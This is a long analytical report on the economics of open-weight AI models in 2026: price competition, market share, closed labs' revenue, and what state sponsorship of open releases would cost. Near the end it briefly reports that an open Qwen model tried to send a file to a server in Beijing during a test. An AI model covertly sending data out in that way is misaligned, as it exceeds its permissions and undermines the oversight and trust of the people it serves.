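Moonshot also limited how far other companies could push K3's price down. Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) reports that the licence lets smaller organisations run the model themselves but restricts large cloud companies' ability to sell it as a service. The price ceiling described earlier depends on many hosts competing for the same customers, so K3 holds prices down less than a model that any cloud company can sell.

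#### Six times or eight times?

For the average open model the discount is much larger, though the published ratios disagree. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied prices and use on the model marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. MIT's summary of the paper, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (Eastwood), gives three versions of the result: closed models cost six times as much, open models cost 87% less, and closed models cost 87% more. These can't all describe the same prices, because if open models cost 87% less, closed models cost nearly eight times as much.

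The original paper contains two calculations of the price gap. Over the whole study, weighted by use, open models averaged 15.66% of the price of closed ones, or roughly a sixth. For the summer alone, the averages were $0.23 and $1.86 per million tokens, which is the 87% reduction. The claim that closed models cost 87% more is a mistake. Both calculations count only input tokens and use the cheapest host for each model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same intelligence.

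A gap this wide suggests that open models had not yet lowered closed prices much. Nagle and Yue also found that prices within each family of models barely changed during their study. They think cheap open alternatives probably limited what closed labs could charge, but they cannot prove it with their data.

### Two stock market falls

Investors reacted strongly to both R1 and K3, but they sold different companies. Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank compared the two episodes in October 2026, in the study that supplied the prices above. He measured the change in closing share prices from the first to the last day of a short window for each release. The R1 window starts four days after the release, because prices moved only once usage figures and outside analyses had circulated.

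| | 24–27 January 2025 (R1) | 15–17 July 2026 (K3) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Zhipu, better known as Z.ai | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |

In Taboga's reading, investors sold Nvidia after R1's release because, if DeepSeek could build a model that good so cheaply, the world might need fewer chips. K3 came with no such claim about costs. It showed that another company could supply a model near the frontier at close to frontier prices. That was worst for companies that sold the same thing and had few other sources of revenue, such as Z.ai, which had made the strongest open model until K3 appeared. Shares in Alibaba, which also has a cloud business and a huge shopping platform, hardly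 moved.

Taboga warns that these are raw price changes, not estimates of the releases' effect. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the one in July also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. These events could have enlarged the falls or hidden part of them, so the figures do not set an upper limit on the effect. The study also chose its windows from market commentary, which is a problem because commentators write most about days when prices fell. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are even less reliable. Neither company had listed its shares, so the study uses futures from cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading can be thin.

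Investors' view of the labs in July 2026 may prove as mistaken as their earlier fear that cheap models would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the period ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

### Who is using the open models?

The best public figures on use also come from OpenRouter. In the week beginning 20 January 2025, when R1 came out, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens. A year later they still handled 62%. By the week beginning 20 July 2026 their share had fallen to 23%, according to estimates by Taboga.

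The four labs' volume grew nearly fortyfold over those eighteen months, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Their share fell because total use grew faster, from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion. R1 frightened investors but hardly changed the labs' share in its first year. Almost all the decline came in the first seven months of 2026, before Moonshot published K3's weights.

If the four labs had kept 62% of the market, they would have handled about 36 trillion tokens that week instead of 13. Only part of that difference was lost sales, because many developers were using cheap models for jobs they would never have run at closed-model prices.

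The labs' share of spending is also much larger than their share of tokens. At the average prices of summer 2025, $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a 23% share of tokens would give the four labs about 70% of spending. This is a rough estimate, because prices have changed since then and some of the other models are also closed.

#### A small and unusual market

Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of spending on model use in 2025. Its customers want to switch between models easily, so they are probably more willing than most to try an open one. Its data excludes the purchases that large companies often make directly from a lab or through a cloud provider, the chatbot subscriptions that millions of people pay for, and the open models that people run on their own machines.

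Some hosts of open models are far bigger than OpenRouter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Fireworks handles more in two days than OpenRouter did in that July week. The shift towards open models is therefore also happening outside OpenRouter, but the 23% figure is weak evidence of the four labs' share of the whole market.

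Downloads are a worse guide to how much the closed labs have been hurt. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year. But downloads are free, and a student can try five models in an afternoon without any closed lab losing a customer.

### Revenue kept growing

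Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In June, Moonshot's sales were running at about $300 million a year, less than Anthropic earned every two days in the third quarter. Other companies also earn money from Moonshot's models, but the Chinese labs themselves earn far less than their American competitors.

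Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but lower prices explain only a little of this. According to the company's share-sale filing, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and growth about 52%, so they account for about five of the 97 percentage points by which growth slowed. Anthropic does not say in the filing which competitors, if any, made the discounts necessary.

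Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but it mainly blamed expensive computing power bought at short notice. A company that pays extra for computing power probably has plenty of customers. If it cannot serve everyone who wants its models, losing some customers to Kimi reduces its revenue very little.

That may change when Anthropic's new data centres open. The company has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and will have far more capacity to fill. It will then lose revenue from any customer who has moved to an open model.

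Open models may have hurt the closed labs even if the labs' revenue is growing, because the labs might have grown faster or charged more without that competition. In the earlier pricing example, the leader gained customers after the free release but lost most of its profit because it had to cut its price. In a booming market, labs could lose profit in a similar way even while they all report record sales.

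Nagle and Yue made a rare attempt to estimate how much open models had cost closed labs in direct sales. They calculated that if open models had vanished and each user had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, spending would have risen by only 1.0–3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the whole market in 2025. This is a low estimate of the harm, because it assumes that closed labs would not have raised their prices without competition from open models. It also predates the surge in open-model use in 2026.

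### The price cuts of summer 2026

The strongest evidence of lost pricing power comes from July and August 2026. On 15 July, before Moonshot had unveiled K3, Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* that OpenAI was considering a 75% price cut for its flagship software. The cut was aimed at Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models.

On 30 July OpenAI cut the prices of its smaller models. The cuts were 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for the mid-range Terra, according to Liu's *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model. Terra then cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, less than K3, according to IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026). OpenAI at first kept its flagship's standard price and charged more for a faster version. On 21 August it cut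 the flagship's price by just over 20%, Beijing News reported.

OpenAI made by far its deepest price cut on Luna, its cheapest model. We would expect this if free models were holding prices down, because they are better substitutes for Luna than for the more expensive Sol. But the timing alone doesn't show whether the cuts came from Chinese competition or other pressures. OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic and Google, and Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) describes customers increasingly worried about their AI bills. Most of the claims linking the cuts to Chinese models come from reporters. Labs have little reason to volunteer such a link, since investors would not want to hear that a free product had forced a price cut.

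Xinhua, citing people in the industry, offers nearly the opposite interpretation. In this account, OpenAI used its size and its own infrastructure to cut prices and squeeze competitors that rent their computing power and do not yet make money. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and may prefer to portray Chinese labs as victims, but large companies can cut prices to squeeze smaller rivals.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens on 16 August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first list-price increase by an open lab, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It now charges half as much outside Beijing's working hours, which suggests it was short of computing power at busy times. The gap between American and Chinese prices therefore narrowed from both sides in a single month.

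Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A company can get a discount from OpenAI by showing that it has tested Kimi, even if it never uses Kimi again. The discount wouldn't show up in usage statistics, which is one reason to give the price cuts more weight than the market shares.

### How far behind are the open models?

The best open model was about three months behind the best closed one in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the date a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days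 since.

| Open model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The last three Chinese releases in the table came closer and closer to the frontier, but a long-term trend is hard to see because Meta's Llama was only 71 days behind in 2024. Nagle and Yue, who used a test of graduate-level science questions, found that the average delay fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks (91 days) in early 2025. That is almost exactly Raschka's latest figure, though the two methods are not directly comparable.

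*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not believe the projection, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. Raschka still found a gap in a measurement published on 3 December.

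Other estimates are similar. Mozilla puts the delay at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task each model can complete half the time, and cites an average of four months from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a wider gap in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, saying in May that China was six to twelve months behind, as Axios reported. Labs may also have stronger unreleased models, which public comparisons would not capture.

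None of this shows that open releases have slowed the American labs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of K3's debut, and it topped the Artificial Analysis rankings. If K3 affected the pace at all, it may have sped Anthropic up.

American companies also release free models that compete with the closed labs. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Meta published a large open model in October. If every Chinese open model disappeared, the closed labs would still face a free alternative about six months behind the frontier, instead of three. The Chinese releases may account for only that three-month difference, although American companies might publish less without Chinese competition.

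### Why do customers stay?

Closed labs have kept many customers who could have switched to better and cheaper open models. Nagle and Yue found many cases in which an open model beat a popular closed one on both quality and price. Qwen 235B, for example, outscored GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, yet developers used GPT-4.1 far more. If everyone in that position had switched, customers would have saved an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025, about 70% of what they spent. The estimate is rough because it assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble everyone else, but it gives some idea of how much of the closed labs' income depends on things other than the model.

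One reason is that customers buy software and support along with the model. A coding assistant such as Claude Code needs software that calls the model repeatedly, runs the code it writes and handles failures, and published weights don't include that software. Taboga compares open models to free server software in the 1990s, which helped the commercial internet grow and increased demand for paid databases and support.

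Mozilla, which promotes open AI, found much the same in a survey of developers. It found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. Developers complained most often about computing costs and security, and only 17% said the models were not good enough.

Switching also means rebuilding permissions and connections to other software, though a large enough saving can make that worthwhile. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed labs have taken the top end of knowledge work first and that open models will spread through the economy much more slowly.

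Banks, hospitals and governments often want a supplier that accepts legal responsibility for mistakes, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. Buying directly from a Chinese lab raises other concerns. Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, and an earlier version of Moonshot's Kimi once showed a user's résumé to a stranger. Companies can keep their data in-house by running the weights privately, but according to Eastwood, many do not realise this.

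Moonshot paused new subscriptions after the K3 launch, turning people away when interest was highest. American labs with more chips could take those customers immediately. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that he expected large platforms such as Databricks to host K3 after the weights came out, which would ease the shortage of capacity. Moonshot's restrictions on big cloud companies may have made that harder.

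### A push from Washington

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic revealed a US order that cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. The order gave some buyers a reason other than price to use open models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, explains that American export rules also covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

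Washington later lifted the restriction, but customers had seen that they could lose access to a closed model overnight. Open weights already on a company's own servers do not carry that risk. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and advertised this advantage. Its shares rose by more than 30% in one day. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that companies and governments would consider Chinese open models and other non-American suppliers, such as France's Mistral, until the rules became clearer.

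The order makes the July usage figures harder to interpret, because some of the labs' lost share may reflect fear of another cutoff. That fear can't explain the whole loss, because Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order, which didn't come until that Friday. The head of the software company Kong also told Axios in July that open-weight use had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were too expensive.

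## What would the sponsorship cost?

Sponsoring open-weight releases could cost a state from about $1 billion to $30 billion in the first year. The cost depends mostly on whether somebody else would pay to develop the models anyway, and on how close to the frontier they have to be.

### Paying for openness or paying for the model

If a lab would build the model anyway, the state only has to cover the profit the lab gives up by publishing the weights. Otherwise, the state also has to pay for development, which costs far more.

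Z.ai's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a company loses by publishing its weights. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports $123 million in API sales, with a gross profit of about $30 million. If Z.ai would have sold twice as much at the same margin by keeping its weights private, publishing them cost it about $30 million in gross profit over those six months, or $60 million a year. Z.ai's research and development cost about ten times as much.

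Publishing weights costs a lab more as its sales grow. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a Chinese report on Moonshot's plan to list its shares, says that Z.ai's revenue was running at $1.6 billion a year by August. At the margin Z.ai earned on its API in the first half, that would yield a gross profit of about $390 million a year, which is also what publishing would cost under the same assumption. This may overstate the cost, because Z.ai roughly doubled its average API price in the first eight months of 2026 while giving its weights away. A lab that expects to gain from publishing, as followers often do, needs no payment.

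### Who pays to run the models?

A lab publishes weights by uploading files, which costs very little. Users then pay for hosting, either on their own machines or through a cloud company.

A sponsor would be unwise to take that cost on. In August 2026 Z.ai tested a cheap model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on two public platforms under another name, and users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. Z.ai prices this model at a tenth of GLM-5.2, which in July cost $1.40 per million input tokens. If every token cost the input price, the bill would be:

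62 trillion tokens × $0.14 per million = $8.7 million in six days, or about $530 million a year.

This price includes some profit, but output tokens cost more than input tokens. A state that made one popular model free to use could therefore spend nearly as much on hosting as Z.ai loses overall in a year.

Outside hosts can also bring the developer money. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of what they earn by hosting Kimi, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Tencent Tech reported that Moonshot was asking for 30%. At that rate, a host that sold $100 million of Kimi use would pay Moonshot $30 million, and Moonshot would not have to buy any chips to earn it.

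### What a development bill includes

A lab uses only a small part of its research computing for the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Most goes to trying out ideas at small scale, generating training data and training models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the split for three companies over roughly a year each. Multiplying its figures gives the last column.

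| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Denain and Wu leave open whether followers spend a larger share on final runs, because they cover only three companies and the margins of error are wide. Followers might do so because they can copy what already works and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not.

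The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax get nearly all their research computing from outside suppliers, so chips appear in their accounts mostly as rent. A state with no spare chips to rent would have to buy them first. The European blueprint for a "CERN for AI" set aside about €25 billion for data centres over three years, many times what the two companies have spent on computing.

Data is harder to price because labs increasingly make it themselves. Z.ai has one model write problems and solutions while another tests them. Much of its spending on data therefore goes to computing. Staff cost less than the industry's reputation for high pay suggests. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that computing costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai.

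### Why the famous figures mislead

DeepSeek became known for training a model for $5.6 million, and later for $294,000, but these figures cover different stages of the work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* explains that the $5.576 million paid for the computing to train the base model, excluding earlier research and experiments. The $294,000 paid for a late stage that turned the base model into R1. Together they come to $5.87 million, excluding salaries.

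If DeepSeek spent the same share of its research computing on final runs as Z.ai or MiniMax did, its total for research computing was:

$5.87 million ÷ 0.226 = $26 million, or $5.87 million ÷ 0.123 = $48 million.

This is only a guess at DeepSeek's real spending, but it shows how much a headline can omit. DeepSeek may still have been unusually efficient, since estimates for American training runs of about the same period range from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But most of DeepSeek's figures are self-reported, and some later analyses questioned them.

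A more recent estimate, from Kotasthane and colleagues, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around 200 million, presumably dollars. They cite Denain and Wu's article, but it contains no such estimate. The nearest figure in the article is the $216 million that Z.ai spent on a whole year of research computing, and only about $27 million of that went on final training runs.

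The estimate could still be right for a model as large as Kimi K3. But if one run cost $200 million and was the lab's only final run that year, the same shares imply that the lab spent between $0.9 billion and $1.6 billion on research computing. A budget of $200 million would not be nearly enough to produce the model from scratch.

### What the Chinese labs spend

Z.ai and MiniMax release open-weight models, and both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts. The table shows their figures for the first half of 2026 in millions of dollars, with Z.ai's converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar. MiniMax's figures come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

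| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 142 | 117 |
| Cost of sales | 105 | 96 |
| Research and development | 317 | 297 |
| Sales and administration | 42 | 57 |
| Adjusted loss | 292 | 293 |
| Pay for all staff (included in the costs above) | 72 | 69 |

The adjusted loss excludes pay in shares and some one-off accounting items. Doubling the six-month figure gives about $585 million a year for each company, which probably understates the loss for 2026 because research spending is still growing. MiniMax lost more in these six months than in all of 2025, for which its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows an adjusted loss of $251 million.

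Private investors have been willing to cover these losses. In July 2026 Z.ai raised about $4 billion in one share sale, enough to cover its losses for almost seven years at the current rate. Mo and Baptista report in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* that analysts expect the company to make an adjusted profit by 2028. If the analysts are right, a state covering only Z.ai's losses could stop paying within about two years.

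DeepSeek and Moonshot do not publish accounts, so we know more about what they raise than what they spend. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work until 2026. DeepSeek then raised about $23 billion in two rounds. Spread over three years, that would be nearly $8 billion a year, about 13 times Z.ai's annual loss. DeepSeek may list its shares in early 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). TechNode has also reported plans for a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips.

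DeepSeek's income was small until recently. LatePost, citing The Information, gives its revenue for January to July 2026 as 475 million yuan, or about $10 million a month. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* puts revenue by September at an annual rate of $1 billion, or $83 million a month, and attributes this to a price rise and continued demand. Either sales jumped late in the summer or the two figures measure different things. LatePost warns that some labs do not explain how they calculate annualised revenue.

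Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May and hopes to raise another $3 billion by listing in Hong Kong, though its sales were running at only about $300 million a year in June. It released three models between January and July, and K3 ranked third overall on one capability index. It seems a lab can get close to the frontier on a few billion dollars a year, or perhaps less.

### Three budgets

The yearly cost depends on which of these expenses the sponsor covers. The three cases below start from 2026 spending and apply a growth rate.

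This report lacks a direct measure of how fast frontier training costs are growing in 2026, so the projection uses the growth rate of installed computing power instead. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3 times a year. Spending could grow more slowly, because each unit of computing gets cheaper. But MiniMax's research spending grew 2.4 times in the year to June 2026, so 2.3 is a reasonable guess.

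#### Topping up private labs

Chinese provinces offer compute vouchers worth 20–50% of the cost of training in the cloud, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. A lab like Z.ai or MiniMax spends about $475 million a year on research, excluding staff pay, and this budget assumes that all of it goes on computing. A 30% voucher would then cost about $142 million per lab, or $710 million for five labs. The budget also assumes that the state buys a stake of 1 billion yuan in each lab, the amount that the national AI fund put into DeepSeek in June. The five stakes would cost $740 million, which the state pays once and may get back. Together, the vouchers and stakes would cost $1.5 billion in the first year.

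None of this requires a lab to publish anything. If the state also had to replace $390 million of lost profit at each lab, the first-year cost would rise to $3.4 billion.

#### Covering one lab's whole cost

If the state paid all of one lab's expenses, and the lab gave up its sales and left hosting to others, the sponsorship would cost about $720 million a year. That figure is based on the annual expenses of Z.ai and MiniMax, which were about $725 million and $710 million, excluding the cost of sales. Giving up all revenue would add only about $135 million to the lab's existing losses, because it would no longer have to pay to serve customers.

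This would pay for a lab of the second rank. Neither company had a model as strong as Kimi K3 in July.

#### Keeping pace with the frontier

We can estimate a frontier lab's research computing in two ways. OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, growing 2.3 times a year, becomes $26 billion in 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates total costs of $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion, or 42%, went on training. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $17.6 billion. If the share has not changed, then:

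$17.6 billion × 4 quarters × 42% = $30 billion a year.

The budget is $28 billion for computing plus a guessed $2 billion for staff, data and administration. That makes $30 billion, with no sales to offset it.

A sponsor might be able to stay a few months behind the leading AI companies without matching their spending. Kai-Fu Lee estimates that Chinese training costs are less than a tenth of those of the top American companies. If he is right, $3 billion would be enough. Epoch AI doubts that learning from the leaders can make up for a tenfold gap in computing, so that figure is optimistic.

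| Strategy | Starting assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topping up five labs | 30% vouchers, plus one stake in each lab | $1.5bn | $1.6bn | $3.8bn | $6.9bn |
| Covering one lab | Costs like those of Z.ai and MiniMax, no sales | $0.7bn | $1.7bn | $3.8bn | $6.2bn |
| Keeping pace, cheaply | A tenth of a leader's cost, no sales | $3bn | $7bn | $16bn | $26bn |
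| Keeping pace, at full price | A leader's cost, no sales | $30bn | $69bn | $159bn | $258bn |

The first two strategies cost about the same, but one supports five labs, because private investors pay most of the bill, and the other supports only one. A state therefore gets little for its money by taking over a lab that investors would gladly fund.

More than half of each total falls in the third year, so a sponsor could start cheaply and discover the full expense later. The totals also depend heavily on how fast research spending grows. Z.ai's research spending grew by only 34% in the year to June 2026. At that rate, covering one lab would cost $3 billion over three years instead of $6.2 billion, and keeping pace at full price would cost about $124 billion instead of $258 billion.

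### Could a state afford it?

China has raised more for a single chip fund than the cheaper strategies would cost. Kotasthane and colleagues report that state-led investment in semiconductors has exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and that the third national chip fund raised $47.5 billion in May 2024. Topping up five labs for three years would take about 15% of that fund, and keeping pace cheaply would take 55%. Keeping pace at full price would cost more than five times the fund, well over the $150 billion figure. The chip funds also get shares and factories for their money, whereas a sponsor that pays for a free model has nothing to sell afterwards.

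American spending is far larger, with Anthropic's commitments alone coming to about $895 billion. The allied project Leicht has in mind would cost about $375 billion over three years. A sponsor trying to undercut that project would spend about 7% as much if it could keep pace for $26 billion, and 69% as much if it had to pay the full price.

For a spoiler, the more relevant comparison is with the income a rival might lose. No joint project has any income yet, so Anthropic has to stand in for one. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would make $68 billion over a year. Dividing the sponsor's first-year cost by that figure gives the share of revenue that a rival would have to lose before the damage exceeded the cost:

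- covering one lab: 1.1%
- topping up five labs: 2.1%
- keeping pace cheaply: 4.4%
- keeping pace at full price: 44%.

The evidence so far points to the lower end of this range. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, which would be $2.4 billion over a year, or 3.5% of revenue. Nearly all of that comes out of profit, because the company serves the same tokens for less money. If open models caused all of those cuts, Anthropic's loss alone would be more than three times the cost of covering one lab and a little less than the cost of keeping pace cheaply. OpenAI and Google would lose money as well.

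That calculation overstates the harm done by the sponsor's money, because it includes price cuts that other competitors would have caused anyway. If only the added harm counts, paying full price to keep up with the frontier looks like a very poor way to hurt a rival, and a state would need some other use for the models to justify the expense.

### Costs that don't appear in the budget

The labs' accounts can be used to estimate roughly what the research in a release is worth to competitors. At Z.ai and MiniMax, 77–88% of research computing went on work other than final training runs. For a lab that spends $475 million a year on research computing, that work would account for $365–420 million. A rival that could skip half of it would save roughly $200 million, though a leader far ahead of the releasing lab would save much less.

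A release can also hurt the sponsor's other labs. In July, Z.ai sold new shares at a price that valued the company at about $95 billion. Days later, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, and Z.ai's shares fell 35%. If they were still trading near the sale price before the fall, Z.ai lost roughly $33 billion in market value, more than the three-year budget for keeping pace cheaply. Kimi K3 may not have caused all of the fall, and a loss of market value is not spending. But if a state had owned shares in both labs, its loss on Z.ai would have offset its gain on Moonshot.

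Harm from misuse is the hardest consequence to estimate. Z.ai reports that since the launch of GLM-5.2, it and security teams have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browsers, and that some had gone unnoticed for more than 20 years. Nearly half were of medium or high severity. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service could use a similar model to look for weaknesses in the sponsor's own banks, ministries and power companies, many of which run the same software.

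Z.ai limits its models' most sensitive cyber capabilities to researchers and institutions it has verified. It can enforce that rule on its own servers, but it cannot check who is running a downloaded copy. A lab can try to remove dangerous abilities before publishing a model, but this may make the model less useful for legitimate security work, and a determined user may be able to restore some of those abilities. The sponsor would therefore have to choose between publishing a weaker model, which would do less damage to the rival's business, and spending more to defend its own computers.

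## Could money, chips and know-how last?

A determined sponsor could probably keep releasing strong models for several years if it funded them itself. Private investors may lose interest in funding free frontier models sooner. Even a rich sponsor would need advanced chips, and it might also need to learn from the leader's models.

### Why shareholders prefer closed models

A shareholder in one lab gains when that lab sells more, but not when a competitor builds on its published model or a foreign cloud company sells access to it. Publishing attracts users and recruits, and a small lab loses little by doing it. But the loss grows with sales, as the earlier estimates for Z.ai showed.

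A high valuation makes that loss harder to accept. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that a new funding round valued Moonshot at over $30 billion. By September, China Money Network put the figure at $50 billion. If investors eventually value Moonshot at 25 times its annual profit, it will have to make a profit of $2 billion a year to justify that price, which is almost seven times its annual rate of sales in June. This would be easier if nobody else could sell its best model.

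Moonshot is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed a confidential application in Hong Kong around the start of September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). A week later, Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) reported that the company might list in Shanghai too, partly because it needs cash and partly because so many companies are waiting to list in Hong Kong.

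Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, considers the open business model deeply flawed. It argues that Chinese start-ups are burning through cash, face impatient investors and subsidise direct competitors by publishing their weights, and that no rational newcomer would spend billions on a base model when it could build on someone else's for free. Caixin expects more commercial restrictions and points to Kimi's licence, which now requires cloud platforms to sign a separate commercial agreement. It proposes charging foreign cloud companies and exempting Chinese ones.

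A sponsor could let its labs collect such a fee abroad and still do most of the damage to the leader. Suppose a lab takes 30% of hosts' revenue, the share Moonshot reportedly wanted. In the earlier pricing example, a host with costs of $4 would then have to charge $5.71 for the quality-80 model. The leader's best price would rise from $14 to $14.86, and its profit from $5 to $5.89.

### What Alibaba did in November

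Alibaba went further than charging hosts when it launched Qwen4-Max, its most capable model, on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) notes that Alibaba had published the weights of only one earlier Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August. The launch was therefore a return to Alibaba's earlier practice, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents it as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. The company still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

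Alibaba more likely closed Qwen4-Max to keep the hosting business than to satisfy shareholders or charge more, since other cloud companies would have to download the model to serve it. Shareholder pressure may not explain the decision, because Alibaba was already a listed company when it published its earlier models. High prices do not seem to have been the aim either, because Alibaba charged $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Kimi K3 at its launch.

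Safety is another possible reason. Alibaba removed training data that would have made the model better at cyberattacks. The launch also came three weeks after the AI company Cohere said that, during a test, an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing.

Other companies' behaviour suggests that the shift towards closed models is slow. Z.ai and MiniMax have kept publishing weights since they listed in January, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two months after it applied to list. Investors have not forced these labs to stop publishing weights, but the labs have been listed for less than a year, and their losses are still growing or only recently began to shrink.

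### DeepSeek's locked-in investors

Liang Wenfeng has arranged DeepSeek's funding so that most investors cannot apply this pressure. Investors bound by the June round's five-year ban on selling also received no voting rights, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report that Reuters could not immediately verify. If the report is right, these investors can neither outvote Liang nor sell their shares before mid-2031.

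DeepSeek also partly answers Caixin's criticism by making money on models that anyone can download. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO* reports gross margins of 70–80% on access to its V4 flagship. If the same margin applied to all of the $1 billion in annual revenue that DeepSeek had reached by September, its gross profit would be $700–800 million a year, more than Z.ai spends on research. Caixin's criticism applies much better to Z.ai, whose margin on API sales was only about 24% in the first half of the year.

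Even so, DeepSeek's openness depends heavily on one man. The Information reports that the company raised outside money this year because it was alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model. If a rival's model could change his mind about investors, he might also reconsider publishing DeepSeek's models after another such release. The possible stock market listing, in Shanghai according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), would also bring in shareholders who can sell whenever they like.

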